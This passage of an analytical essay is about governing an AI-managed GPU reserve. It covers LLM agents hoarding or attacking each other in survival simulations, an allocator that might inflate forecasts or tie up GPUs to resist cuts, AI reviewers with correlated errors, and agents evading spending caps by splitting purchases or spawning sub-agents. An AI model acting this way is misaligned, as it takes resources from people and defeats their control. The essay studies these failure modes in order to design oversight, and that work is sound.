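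The assigned objective may explain most of this apparent hoarding. The prompt made survival each agent's primary goal and attached no penalty to holding a surplus, which means c_o = 0 in the formula for the best stock. Some agents also misjudged their needs. One copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 16 units with at most nine turns left and described its supply as "dangerously low". Adding a few sentences about guilt and satisfaction cut what Qwen 2.5 72B took at the generous level from about 227 units to 37, so at least some of the behavior was easy to change.

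Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, did not give their agents a survival goal, so their study is a better test of habits learned in training. The agents moved around a grid, collected energy, and could share it, reproduce, or kill each other for it. In one version, energy was plentiful and agents could reproduce once they had 150 units. Most copies of GPT-4o-mini did so near that level, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first.

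In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%.

Masumori and Ikegami read this as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which goes too far. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as five attacks in one condition and one in another would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The prompt also told agents that they would "die" without energy and listed killing among their options, so a model might have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

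In another test, more relevant to defense, they told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. Four models, including GPT-4o, complied in only a third of trials, although one of them, GPT-4o-mini, complied only half the time even when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. The more capable models were more willing to sacrifice themselves to follow an instruction, whereas one would expect them to be less willing if self-preservation grew with ability. All these models are now old, and neither simulation had anyone in charge who tried to take a stock back.

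### Why a central allocator is hard to overrule

People may find it hard to shrink a reserve even if the allocator does nothing to stop them. Once the pool works well, teams keep fewer spare GPUs of their own, and the staff who used to allocate GPUs move to other jobs. Every team then depends on the allocator, including teams that think its decisions are wrong.

Suppose managers discover that the pool holds 185 GPUs when it should hold 120. If they can recover the surplus only by switching the allocator off for a week, and nobody else can release GPUs in the meantime, the sixteen teams will be short by about 96 GPUs in total. If a missing GPU counts 43 times as much as an idle one, that shortage is as bad as leaving the 65 surplus GPUs idle for more than a year. Even a one-day stop is as bad as about nine weeks of idleness. The managers would be sensible to leave the pool alone, and an allocator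 with a much worse fault might be left running for the same reason. With sixteen local allocators, they could stop one and disrupt only one team.

The allocator may also supply the figures by which people judge it. If it reports that the teams' combined need has a standard deviation of 90 GPUs when the true figure is 60, a penalty of only about 50 to 1 appears enough to justify a pool of 185. An honest forecasting error would have the same effect as a deliberate misstatement. An oversized pool also has hardly any shortages, which gives the allocator an excellent record. Managers in California's parks department could protect hidden money by leaving a wrong number uncorrected, but an AI allocator's wrong number could protect its stock even if no person or AI had decided to protect it.

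### How to test for defense

Nobody has yet reported an AI system that ran a reserve for other teams and resisted when people tried to take the reserve back. A test would have to distinguish resistance from the ordinary difficulty of overruling an allocator that everyone depends on.

The organization would first need its own record of the stock and the requests, taken directly from the machines and the teams so that the allocator can't alter it. It could then change the shortage penalty from 99:1 to 9:1 and see whether the pool falls from about 140 GPUs to about 77. If it does, the large stock came from the objective; otherwise, the forecasts are the next thing to check.

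To test whether an allocator will defend its reserve, managers have to give it an order that goes against its objective. They could take back part of the reserve at random times, sometimes announcing the cut a few days ahead and sometimes announcing only routine maintenance, and compare what the allocator does after each kind of notice. Signs of defense would include the allocator tying up GPUs in long jobs just before a cut, raising its forecasts without new evidence, or changing who has access to the machines. An open warning that the cut will cause shortages would not count as defense, because people need to hear it.

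A simple fixed-rule program should go through the same cuts for comparison, because jobs take time to shut down and the resulting delay isn't evidence of the allocator's aims. Behavior would suggest that the allocator is defending the reserve only if the fixed-rule program doesn't show it and it appears more often before a cut than before maintenance.

The organization would also have to make many cuts. If an allocator gave up the stock without resistance 20 times in a row, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cuts in a row without resistance, and even those would be weak evidence of how the allocator would respond to a cut much larger than any the organization had tried.

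## Reserves held by people

An AI allocator can't refuse to hand back GPUs that it never controlled. In the simplest way of limiting the dangers of a pool, people keep the credentials and AI only forecasts and advises. For the sixteen teams, it could work like this:

1. Once a year, managers set the size of the pool, here 120 GPUs, and each team's share of it.
2. An AI system forecasts the teams' needs and recommends releases.
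3. Ordinary software makes small releases within limits that the managers have set.
4. A named person decides on anything larger and records the reason.

Having people hold the reserve helps most in preventing the AI from defending it. If managers want to cut the pool to 60 GPUs, the AI has no credentials to stop them, although it could still mislead them with inflated forecasts. The arrangement protects less against capture. An intruder who takes over the AI can only make bad recommendations and trigger small releases, but one who steals the named person's password can take everything. The largest stock under one controller is still 120 GPUs, though a person now controls it. Protection against misdirection depends on whether that person notices bad advice and has good judgment.

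### How Ai2 stopped ranking jobs and started budgeting time

Ai2 has adopted much of this arrangement, without an AI adviser. It has thousands of GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024, and about 150 researchers, who at any moment request two or three times the supply. Strictly speaking, it has no reserve, because it holds nothing back, but it has the same problem of deciding who gets the next GPU.

Ai2's old scheduler ranked jobs by priority, and researchers could protect a job from being stopped to make room for another. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could use at once. Ai2 reports that this system broke down. Researchers held GPUs with empty jobs so that they could debug without waiting. They could also mark any job as high priority without penalty, and eventually only jobs marked that way ran. The engineers on call spent most of their ticket time negotiating with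 the owners of protected jobs that were running on faulty machines.

Ai2 first tried to control priorities more tightly, then gave important projects their own GPUs. That brought back the drawback of local reserves. Some teams' GPUs sat idle while other teams waited, because teams are ready to train models at different times.

Under Ai2's new system, leaders assign shares of GPU time before the jobs exist, and managers divide their shares among the projects below them. Ai2 reasons that nobody can forecast what researchers will need, since that depends on how their experiments turn out, but leaders can decide in advance how much each line of research matters. In an example from Park's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's account, a program with 70% of a cluster gives half of that to one project. The project can then count on 35% of the cluster, however long the queue is elsewhere.

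The scheduler still chooses which job runs next, but now only jobs that draw on a project's budget are protected from interruption for a minimum time. A researcher who runs an empty job to hold GPUs wastes the team's own GPU time.

Park reports a 30-day trial in which teams received 98% of the GPU time they were due, and the worst-served of the 15 team allocations received 90%. The time within which nine out of ten debugging jobs start fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74%, because jobs leave a faulty machine once their minimum time is up.

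Occupancy, the share of available GPU time assigned to some job, was 98% both before and after the change, but it counts empty jobs the same as real ones. The delivery figure shows only that the scheduler followed the shares the leaders chose, and doesn't measure whether those shares were right.

A full cluster can start a job in 30 seconds because protection on running jobs keeps expiring. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 GPUs are all running jobs with eight hours of protection, and that these jobs started at evenly spaced times. Protection then runs out on 125 GPUs an hour, or one about every 29 seconds. New jobs can take these GPUs, so the cluster doesn't need to keep any idle as a reserve. This works much less well for a job that needs hundreds of GPUs at once. Ai2 is still investigating long waits for large jobs, which happen because the free capacity is scattered in small pieces.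 Interactive sessions have also become less convenient because they get at most eight hours of protection.

Charging teams for GPU time is probably safer than rewarding them for high utilization. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues about a search company that gave jobs dedicated machines only if their users could guarantee high utilization. Users responded by putting infinite loops in their code. At Ai2, such a loop would use up the budget of the team that wrote it. But charging gives teams more reason to lobby for larger budgets, and the people who set the budgets have to resist that pressure.

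### Who gets the windfall

Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied how well managers resist that kind of pressure. They obtained the internal accounts of an unnamed multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and twenty business units. Its reserve was money, but the question of who gets the spare resources is the same.

Between 2002 and 2006, the company's headquarters received eight large windfalls from selling stakes in other firms. The average windfall was about two and a half times the whole company's annual capital investment. The units had not planned for the money, and those firms had little to do with the units' business, so the windfalls make a fairly clean test. Glaser and colleagues scored the 43 people who ran the units on six measures of power and connections, including their years in senior posts and whether they shared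 something with the chief executive, such as a university or a native language.

Investment rose by about 40% on average in the quarters with a windfall. The more powerful managers increased theirs about 40% more than their peers did, after allowing for differences in the units' investment opportunities. *Opening the black box* (2013), the published version, finds that these managers overinvested and that their units performed worse afterwards, which makes it less likely that greater ability justified their larger increases. The study covers only one company, and power was not randomly assigned to its managers.

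The company made its decisions in two stages, and the second left more room for favors. The first stage, budgeting, ran from January to November and involved standardized forms and several rounds of negotiation. Almost every unit padded its budget, and 83% of the time units invested less than they had planned. Glaser and colleagues found no significant link between this padding and a manager's power.

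During the year, units could make small investments on their own. Investments above a threshold, which ranged from 0.7% to 2.3% of the units' average total assets, needed the executive board's approval even if they were in the budget. The unit had to calculate the investment's expected value, but the board also considered looser criteria such as strategic fit and the manager's reputation. This stage was quicker and less formal, and a well-connected manager with an unspent budget could use it to ask for more when the company had plenty of cash.

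The named person who releases exceptional amounts from a GPU pool makes the same kind of decision, and has the most room for favors when the pool is fullest. Here an AI adviser could be useful even if nobody is obliged to follow it. If it ranked the requests without knowing who had made them, the record would show each time the person departed from the ranking, and auditors could check whether the same teams kept benefiting. (The content of a request may still give away who wrote it.)

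### A reserve spent on foreseeable needs

People can also drain a reserve on needs that are not surprises at all. The UK Treasury keeps a central Reserve for government departments. It is meant for a small number of pressures that departments could not foresee, cannot avoid and cannot absorb in their own budgets. HM Treasury's *Government response to the OBR review of the March 2024 forecast* (2024) gives these figures for day-to-day spending in the financial year 2024–25:

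| £ billion | February 2024 | March 2024, after the Budget | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that met the Reserve's normal criteria, with technical adjustments | 5.9 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| All pressures on departments' budgets | 23.8 | 27.8 | 35.3 |
| The Reserve | 12.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

In March, before the financial year began, the government took £3.5 billion out of the Reserve to raise budgets for the health service and local government. By July, normal claims alone would have used 93% of what remained. Other pressures came to £26.7 billion, including £9.4 billion for that year's public pay awards, £6.4 billion for asylum and illegal migration, and £2.9 billion for railways. After allowing for the Reserve and expected underspending, the Treasury was still £21.9 billion short.

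Much of this was predictable. HM Treasury's *Fixing the foundations*, an audit published in July 2024, says that most of the pressures the government had funded the year before could reasonably be expected to return. But the government had not reviewed departments' budgets as a whole since 2021. It had fixed those budgets in cash, on a forecast that prices would rise by about 7% in three years. By 2024, the forecast for the same period was 15%. The government had also assumed that the Reserve would pay for policies it had announced since 2021.

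The audit came from a new government with an interest in blaming the last one, and the pay figure includes awards that the new ministers chose to accept in full. But the estimate for March, when the previous government was still in office, was already three times the Reserve.

If teams' ordinary budgets are too small, they will draw on the pool every week and leave it empty when an emergency comes, which is nearly the opposite of hoarding. Annual shares therefore have to be revised every year. If a share goes unrevised for three years, the pool becomes a second budget, and whoever controls exceptions ends up deciding ordinary spending as well.

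Departments also keep small reserves of their own alongside the central one. They underspend their final limits by 1.1% on average, which HM Treasury attributes partly to lopsided incentives. Departments usually have to explain overspending, but not underspending, to a parliamentary committee.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official forecasts, learned the extent of the pressures only in July. It said it would have reached a materially different judgment in March if it had known. The government has since accepted its recommendation of a quarterly report on the Reserve's size, commitments and pressures. Managers of a GPU pool could publish the same three figures every week with almost no effort.

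### A promised share that nobody could check

A holder can also promise a share and not deliver it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured, over the next four years. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that the team never came close to receiving the 20%.

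The promise was hard to check from the start because it could mean either a fifth of those chips throughout the four years or a total amount of computing that OpenAI could leave until the last year. On the second reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise by giving the team very little compute in the first ten months, but the team no longer existed to receive the rest.

Because Ai2 had defined each team's share and measured what each team got, it could report that its worst-served team received 90% of its share. Without such a record, a team can complain about individual refusals but can't easily prove that together they broke a promise. At OpenAI, the team went without the compute even though no AI was guarding it.

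### Whether the person really decides

Human control means little if the person approves whatever the AI recommends. Suppose the AI agents on each of the sixteen teams make 30 requests a day, 480 in total. To judge a request properly, a reviewer has to find out what the job is for, what similar jobs have used, and who will go without. If that takes six minutes, reviewing all the requests would take 48 hours of work a day, or about seven people working seven hours each. A single reviewer working seven hours would have about 52 seconds per request.

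A reviewer who works nine to five on weekdays is also away for 76% of the week. A request that arrives at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average for review, and one that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday. Some work can't wait even a minute, such as the live customer services that run alongside weeks-long training jobs on the GPUs Kafonek and Dorsey describe at Runway.

If software settled 95% of the requests, the reviewer would have 24 a day, or 2.4 hours of work. That is manageable, but enough time doesn't guarantee independent judgment. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how 27 radiologists classified breast scans when given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced,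 the figures were 80% and 20%.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to do better than people alone when they were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

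The radiologists' results give a rough estimate of what could happen with the GPU pool. Suppose the AI gives bad advice on 5% of the 24 daily requests, or 1.2 a day. A reviewer who does as well as the experienced radiologists would correct about 0.55 of these and wrongly change about 4 of the 22.8 good recommendations. The review is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrong change to a good recommendation.

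That may well be true of a release that empties the pool, but probably not of one that lends five GPUs for an afternoon. So the case for human review rests on catching attacks and rare, large mistakes, which doesn't require the person to allocate better than the AI on an average day. But rare mistakes are easy to miss, because as AI advice improves, a reviewer may go months without seeing a bad recommendation and stop looking for one.

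An organization can test whether a reviewer actually controls the reserve by slipping a few deliberately bad recommendations into the reviewer's queue each month and counting how many the reviewer refuses. One might be a release to a project that has already ended. The organization should block these releases even if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer who approves nearly all of them is not controlling the reserve, even with formal authority over it.

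### Small releases by rule, large ones by hand

The review load and the delays are reasons to let software make small releases immediately and leave exceptions to a person. The limit on automatic releases has to apply to the total a team has on loan rather than to each request. Otherwise a team that wants 30 GPUs can ask for five six times. There also has to be a limit for all teams combined, because sixteen teams with five GPUs each would have taken 80 of the 120 without human review.

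A lower limit gives better protection against capture and misdirection but calls on the person more often. With independent needs that follow a bell curve, the running example gives:

| GPUs that software may release in total | Most that a fault in the software or its AI adviser can misdirect | Weeks in which the teams need more than that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | 40 | 25% |
| 80 | 80 | 9% |
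| 120 | 120 | 2.3%, with nothing left to release |

The middle column is correct only if neither the AI nor the software can change the limit. If the AI uses an administrator's account that can raise the limit from 40 to 120, the AI controls the whole pool.

With a limit of 40, a person has to act in about one week in four. In those weeks, the teams need an average of 34 more GPUs from the pool. If the need arises at a random time and the only reviewer works office hours, the teams lose a little over 500 GPU-hours waiting. A reviewer on call who answers within half an hour would reduce that to about 17, but would sometimes be woken at night. A delay makes an experiment start late, but it may take a live service down.

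Urgent work may need a way around the person who holds the reserve, and one option is to count urgent use more heavily against a user's later priority. On a cluster covered by the University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, an hour of GPU time counts against the user's fair share as eight ordinary hours in the interactive tier and four in the protected tier. Heavy users then queue behind lighter ones. The record of past use halves every two days, so after six days the eight hours count as one. Researchers with urgent work can use these tiers without asking anyone, but those who use them constantly soon end up at the back of the queue.

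The prospect of losing their team's place in the queue restrains people who expect to need the cluster next week. It won't deter an intruder, so emergency releases also need a hard limit. If managers let software release 40 GPUs in ordinary use and another 20 in emergencies, a fault can misdirect 60 without anyone's approval.

The other 60 still depend on one person, who may be asleep, careless, or biased toward a particular team. Requiring several reviewers to agree in turn would make favors harder to arrange, but an urgent request would have to wait for every reviewer.

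## Approval in layers

Each layer of approval makes the pool safer but harder to use. A second reviewer can catch a favor or a mistake that the first one let through, but can also refuse a request that deserved approval.

### Requiring everyone's approval or anyone's

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones (the numbers are made up). If a second reviewer with the same approval rates checks whatever the first approves, and their errors are independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good requests and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones pass both. A third such reviewer cuts these to about 73% and 0.8%. In general, if each of n independent reviewers approves a request with probability p, it passes all of them with probability pⁿ.

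An organization could instead release GPUs when any one reviewer approves. With n reviewers who each approve with probability p, a request succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With two reviewers, 99% of good requests and 36% of bad ones succeed.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared these two rules for organizations that choose which projects to fund. In the 1985 draft, they explain that the rules give different results only when the two reviewers disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Here the probability is 18% for good requests and 32% for bad ones. If good and bad requests are equally common and matter equally, a disputed request is more likely to be bad, so requiring both approvals is better.

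But most requests to a GPU pool are probably good. If only 5% are bad, there are nearly eleven disputed good requests for each disputed bad one. Requiring both approvals is better only if a bad release does at least eleven times as much harm as a good one does good. The same threshold applies to adding a second reviewer to a first. For a third reviewer the ratio is 48, because few bad requests are left to catch and the reviewer still refuses a tenth of the good ones. A release that could empty the pool may justify a third reviewer, but a loan of five GPUs to a live service almost certainly doesn't.

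### When strict approval keeps the pool idle

Suppose, as before, that 24 requests a day need review and that 1.2 of them are bad. A single reviewer wrongly refuses 2.3 requests a day and lets a bad one through about once every four days. Three reviewers in sequence let a bad one through only about once every 104 days, but they wrongly refuse 6.2 requests a day. If each reviewer takes half an hour to answer, an urgent request waits an hour and a half.

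The GPUs behind those refusals sit idle while a team needs them. That is hoarding, even though every reviewer is only being careful.

Teams will respond by keeping GPUs of their own. In the running example, a spare GPU is worth keeping if a team would otherwise lack it in more than 2.3% of weeks. A team that relies on the pool lacks the GPU when it needs one and the reviewers refuse. Three reviewers together refuse 27% of good requests, so each team would keep about 21 GPUs, because it needs more than that in 8.4% of weeks and 27% of 8.4% is 2.3%. The sixteen teams would then hold about 336 GPUs, which with the pool's 120 makes 456, nearly the 480 they started with.

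| Rule | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | GPUs worth keeping per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 11 |
| Two in sequence | 81% | 4% | 18 |
| Three in sequence | 73% | 0.8% | 21 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 0 |
| Two, with a third if they disagree | 97% | 10% | 0 |

The last column leaves out delays, which would make teams keep more, and the chance to ask again after a refusal, which would let them keep less.

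The rule in the last row does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of request. It also needs fewer reviews than three reviewers in sequence, about 2.2 per request compared with 2.6, because the third reviewer sees only disputed cases. However, it lets through more bad requests than two reviewers in sequence. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat the number of reviewers and the degree of consensus required as choices to be weighed against the cost of evaluation.

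Reviewers may also become less strict when they know that others will check the same request. In the model from the 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in sequence should set a lower bar than reviewers who can approve alone. If two reviewers each relaxed enough to approve 95% of good requests and 40% of bad ones, together they would approve 90% of good requests and 16% of bad ones, which is only slightly better than one careful reviewer.

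### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, a bad request that passes the first review has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% chance of passing the second. As a result, 12% of bad requests get through instead of 4%. If the second reviewer always copied the first, the extra layer would delay requests without stopping any more of the bad ones.

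AI reviewers can behave like this without seeing each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models agreed more often when they shared a company or architecture, but more accurate models also agreed more often even when they shared neither.

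These percentages don't carry over directly to approvals. Two reviewers who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same request. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged, for instance, whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

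If the average correlation between reviewers' errors is ρ, n reviewers provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers. Groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4 and 6. Many of the items were ambiguous, which might explain some of the shared errors, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7.

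Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would be. If errors on GPU requests were equally correlated, two reviewers who each approve 20% of bad requests would both approve about 13% of them.

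Studies differ on whether it helps to use models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

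The case for using a different model as the reviewer is stronger when the work being checked is an AI's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covers 37 models and nine sets of problems. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different family than the solver, and least when a model checked itself. More capable models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. So an agent's request for GPUs should at least not go to a copy of the same model.

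A weaker reviewer can be useful because it makes different mistakes. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Although the small models were wrong about a third of the time, these figures imply that a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.8% for two of the three leading models. But if a small model also had to approve each request, it would refuse many good ones. It might work better to have it raise objections for a person to settle.

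### The AI manager in Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one AI agent overseeing another. Claude had been running a shop for Anthropic's staff and giving away too much. In the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away by half. The manager refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop money just as discounts do.

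Some of the requests may have been reasonable, so an approval rate of eight in nine doesn't prove that the manager was careless. The refunds are stronger evidence, because they suggest that some of the generosity moved from discounts to refunds. The manager doesn't deserve full credit for the fall in discounts, because Anthropic also gave Claude a newer model, better tools and better instructions during this phase, and customers grew tired of asking for deals. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

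According to Anthropic, the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. For example, an engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Required procedures helped more than the manager did. Before answering a request for a new product, Claude had to look up the price and delivery time instead of guessing. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. The lookup supplied facts that neither agent had. For a GPU pool, a required check of what similar jobs used in the past might likewise help more than having another AI reviewer read the same request.

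A more capable manager might have done better. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 200 programming tasks, where one agent planned and reviewed the other's work. A weak manager and a weak worker solved 42% of the tasks, while the weak agent solved 44% on its own. That gap is about four tasks, so the manager may have made no difference. With a strong manager, the weak worker solved 62%, about as many as the strong agent solved alone.

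### Thresholds and running totals

Most organizations can't have several people review every request, so they add layers of approval as the amount grows. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling payments by AI agents, gives the example of a company's purchasing agent that can spend up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice on its own. A $50,000 purchase from a new supplier needs approval from the employee who supervises the agent and from a second person.

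Thresholds give people a reason to stay just below them. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a reform that let public bodies choose which contractors could compete for contracts below certain values. Contract values then bunched just under the new thresholds, especially in construction and services.

One answer is to ban splitting a purchase, but such a ban depends on what the buyer knew. The US Army's rule on *Split Purchases* forbids employees with purchase cards to split a known need into smaller purchases to stay under a limit, even if several employees make the purchases. An employee who buys $6,000 of goods on Monday and another $5,000 on Wednesday has not broken the rule if the second request was unexpected. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the employee knew about the second need on Monday.

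A limit on the running total works without knowing the buyer's intentions. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, which each pass the $100 check but together exceed the daily limit by $20. The software can catch this only if it keeps a total and compares $180 + $90 with $250 before the third purchase. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the cap, since it may simply buy things as it needs them.

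The total also has to cover the right period. If the daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can make two $90 payments just before midnight and two just after, spending $360 within minutes. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would stop the third payment. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed protocol for spending by AI agents, combines a limit per transaction with limits on rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals.

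Requests that arrive together can also get around a running total. Suppose the agent has spent $180 and makes two $60 requests at once. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $240, but the agent ends up spending $300 in total. The software therefore has to reserve the first $60 before it checks the second request. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposal closely related to *Provable Authority*, includes such a step.

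An agent that can create other agents may get around the cap without breaking any rule. If it starts ten sub-agents, each with a daily allowance of $250, they can spend $2,500 a day between them. *Concordat* (2026), a software tool for coordinating AI agents, subtracts each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's to prevent this. An early version also accepted negative amounts, so a parent could have increased its own allowance by $100 by giving a sub-agent an allowance of −$100. The next version fixed this bug.

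The running total for GPUs should count what a team has on loan, as with the small automatic releases described earlier. A cap on GPU-hours is also useful, because a team that borrows five GPUs and never returns them stays under a limit of five. The total has to include GPUs that leave the pool by any route, or the allocator may do what the AI manager did with refunds.

### What makes another layer worth having

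A reviewer who sees only a summary may miss what a colleague with the full file would catch. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an invented insurance application contains five facts that matter to the decision. A series of AI steps summarizes the file, and each summary is faithful to the one before. The human reviewer sees only one of the five facts and approves an application that should have gone to further review. The example shows why a second reviewer of GPU requests should have the original request and the machines' own usage records. It is also better to withhold the first reviewer's verdict until the second has reached one, because that makes copying harder.

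Whoever prepares the figures can decide whether a reviewer sees a request. Suppose a person must review any request with three or more warning signs, but an AI system first removes the signs it considers minor. If it reduces four signs to two, the request never reaches the person. The software that applies the threshold should therefore count the signs in the original records. Kurady and colleagues add that an AI system that checks such judgments needs to be independent of the one that made them, or it may make the same judgments.

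A reviewer's independence also depends on who controls it. In Wang's protocol, an agent can't approve a request from its own sub-agent. Likewise, an AI reviewer should not take instructions from the team that wants the GPUs, or run under an account that the team can change. Letting the reviewer and the requester talk freely is also risky. In the newspaper's test of the AI shop, the AI manager resisted the forged board documents at first, but accepted them after discussing them with the shopkeeper.

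Finally, a team must not be able to overcome a refusal by resubmitting the same request. If each attempt at a bad request has an independent 4% chance of passing both reviewers, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 56%, and an AI agent can write 20 versions in minutes. Reviewers therefore need to see earlier refusals, and a reworded request should count as the same request unless the team has new evidence. The approval must also be for a fixed amount, so that a team can't get consent for 20 GPUs and then expand the job to 60.

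Even a reviewer with all these advantages can stop only the requests that come up for review. If the program that carries out approved releases holds the credentials for all 120 GPUs, an intruder who takes over that program can move them without anyone's approval. To prevent this, the organization would have to divide the credentials among several holders who must act together to move the GPUs.

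## Splitting custody of the reserve

An organization can split custody by dividing the stock into separate pools, each with its own holder. It can also keep one pool and release GPUs only when at least t of its m holders agree. "Split custody" sometimes means a weaker arrangement in which one party proposes releases, another carries them out and a third audits them.

### Separate pools

Suppose the organization divides n teams equally among k pools. Each pool serves n/k teams, so by the square-root rule it holds zσ√(n/k). All k pools together hold k times as much, which comes to zσ√(nk). If we multiply the largest stock by the total, k cancels out and leaves z²σ²n. For the sixteen teams that product is 14,400, however many pools there are:

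| Pools | Teams in each | GPUs in each pool | GPUs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 8 | 85 | 170 |
| 4 | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| 8 | 2 | 42 | 339 |
| 16 | 1 | 30 | 480 |

Halving the largest stock therefore takes four times as many pools and doubles the total stock. If each pool has a 2% chance of capture a year, going from one pool to four raises the average annual loss from 2.4 GPUs to 4.8. The chance of losing 120 or more in a year falls from 2% to about 0.23%, because intruders have to capture at least two pools in the same year.

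Splitting the reserve requires far fewer extra GPUs when the teams' needs rise together, because pooling saves little in that case. At a correlation of 0.3, a single pool needs 281 GPUs, while four pools need 83 each, or 331 in total. The organization needs 18% more GPUs, but the largest stock is 71% smaller.

Separate pools also make an allocator easier to overrule. If managers switch off one of four allocators for a week, and its teams can't share in the meantime, those teams are about 24 GPUs short in total, compared with 96 when one allocator serves everybody.

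All this depends on the pools being separate in practice. The thieves who robbed Binance emptied five wallets through one signing service, so for them k was 1. Lending between pools can have a similar but milder effect. If each of four pools automatically lends up to 10 GPUs to any other, an intruder in one pool can reach 90 GPUs instead of 60.

### Sharing authority over one pool

Shared authority keeps the total at 120, because all sixteen teams still draw on the same pool. But it is hard to give a group a power that no smaller group has. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

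Shamir's solution uses a curve instead of locks. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a curve that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each holder one point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the heights are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work back to its height at x = 0. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points don't determine the curve, and because Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, every possible secret is equally likely to someone who has only two.

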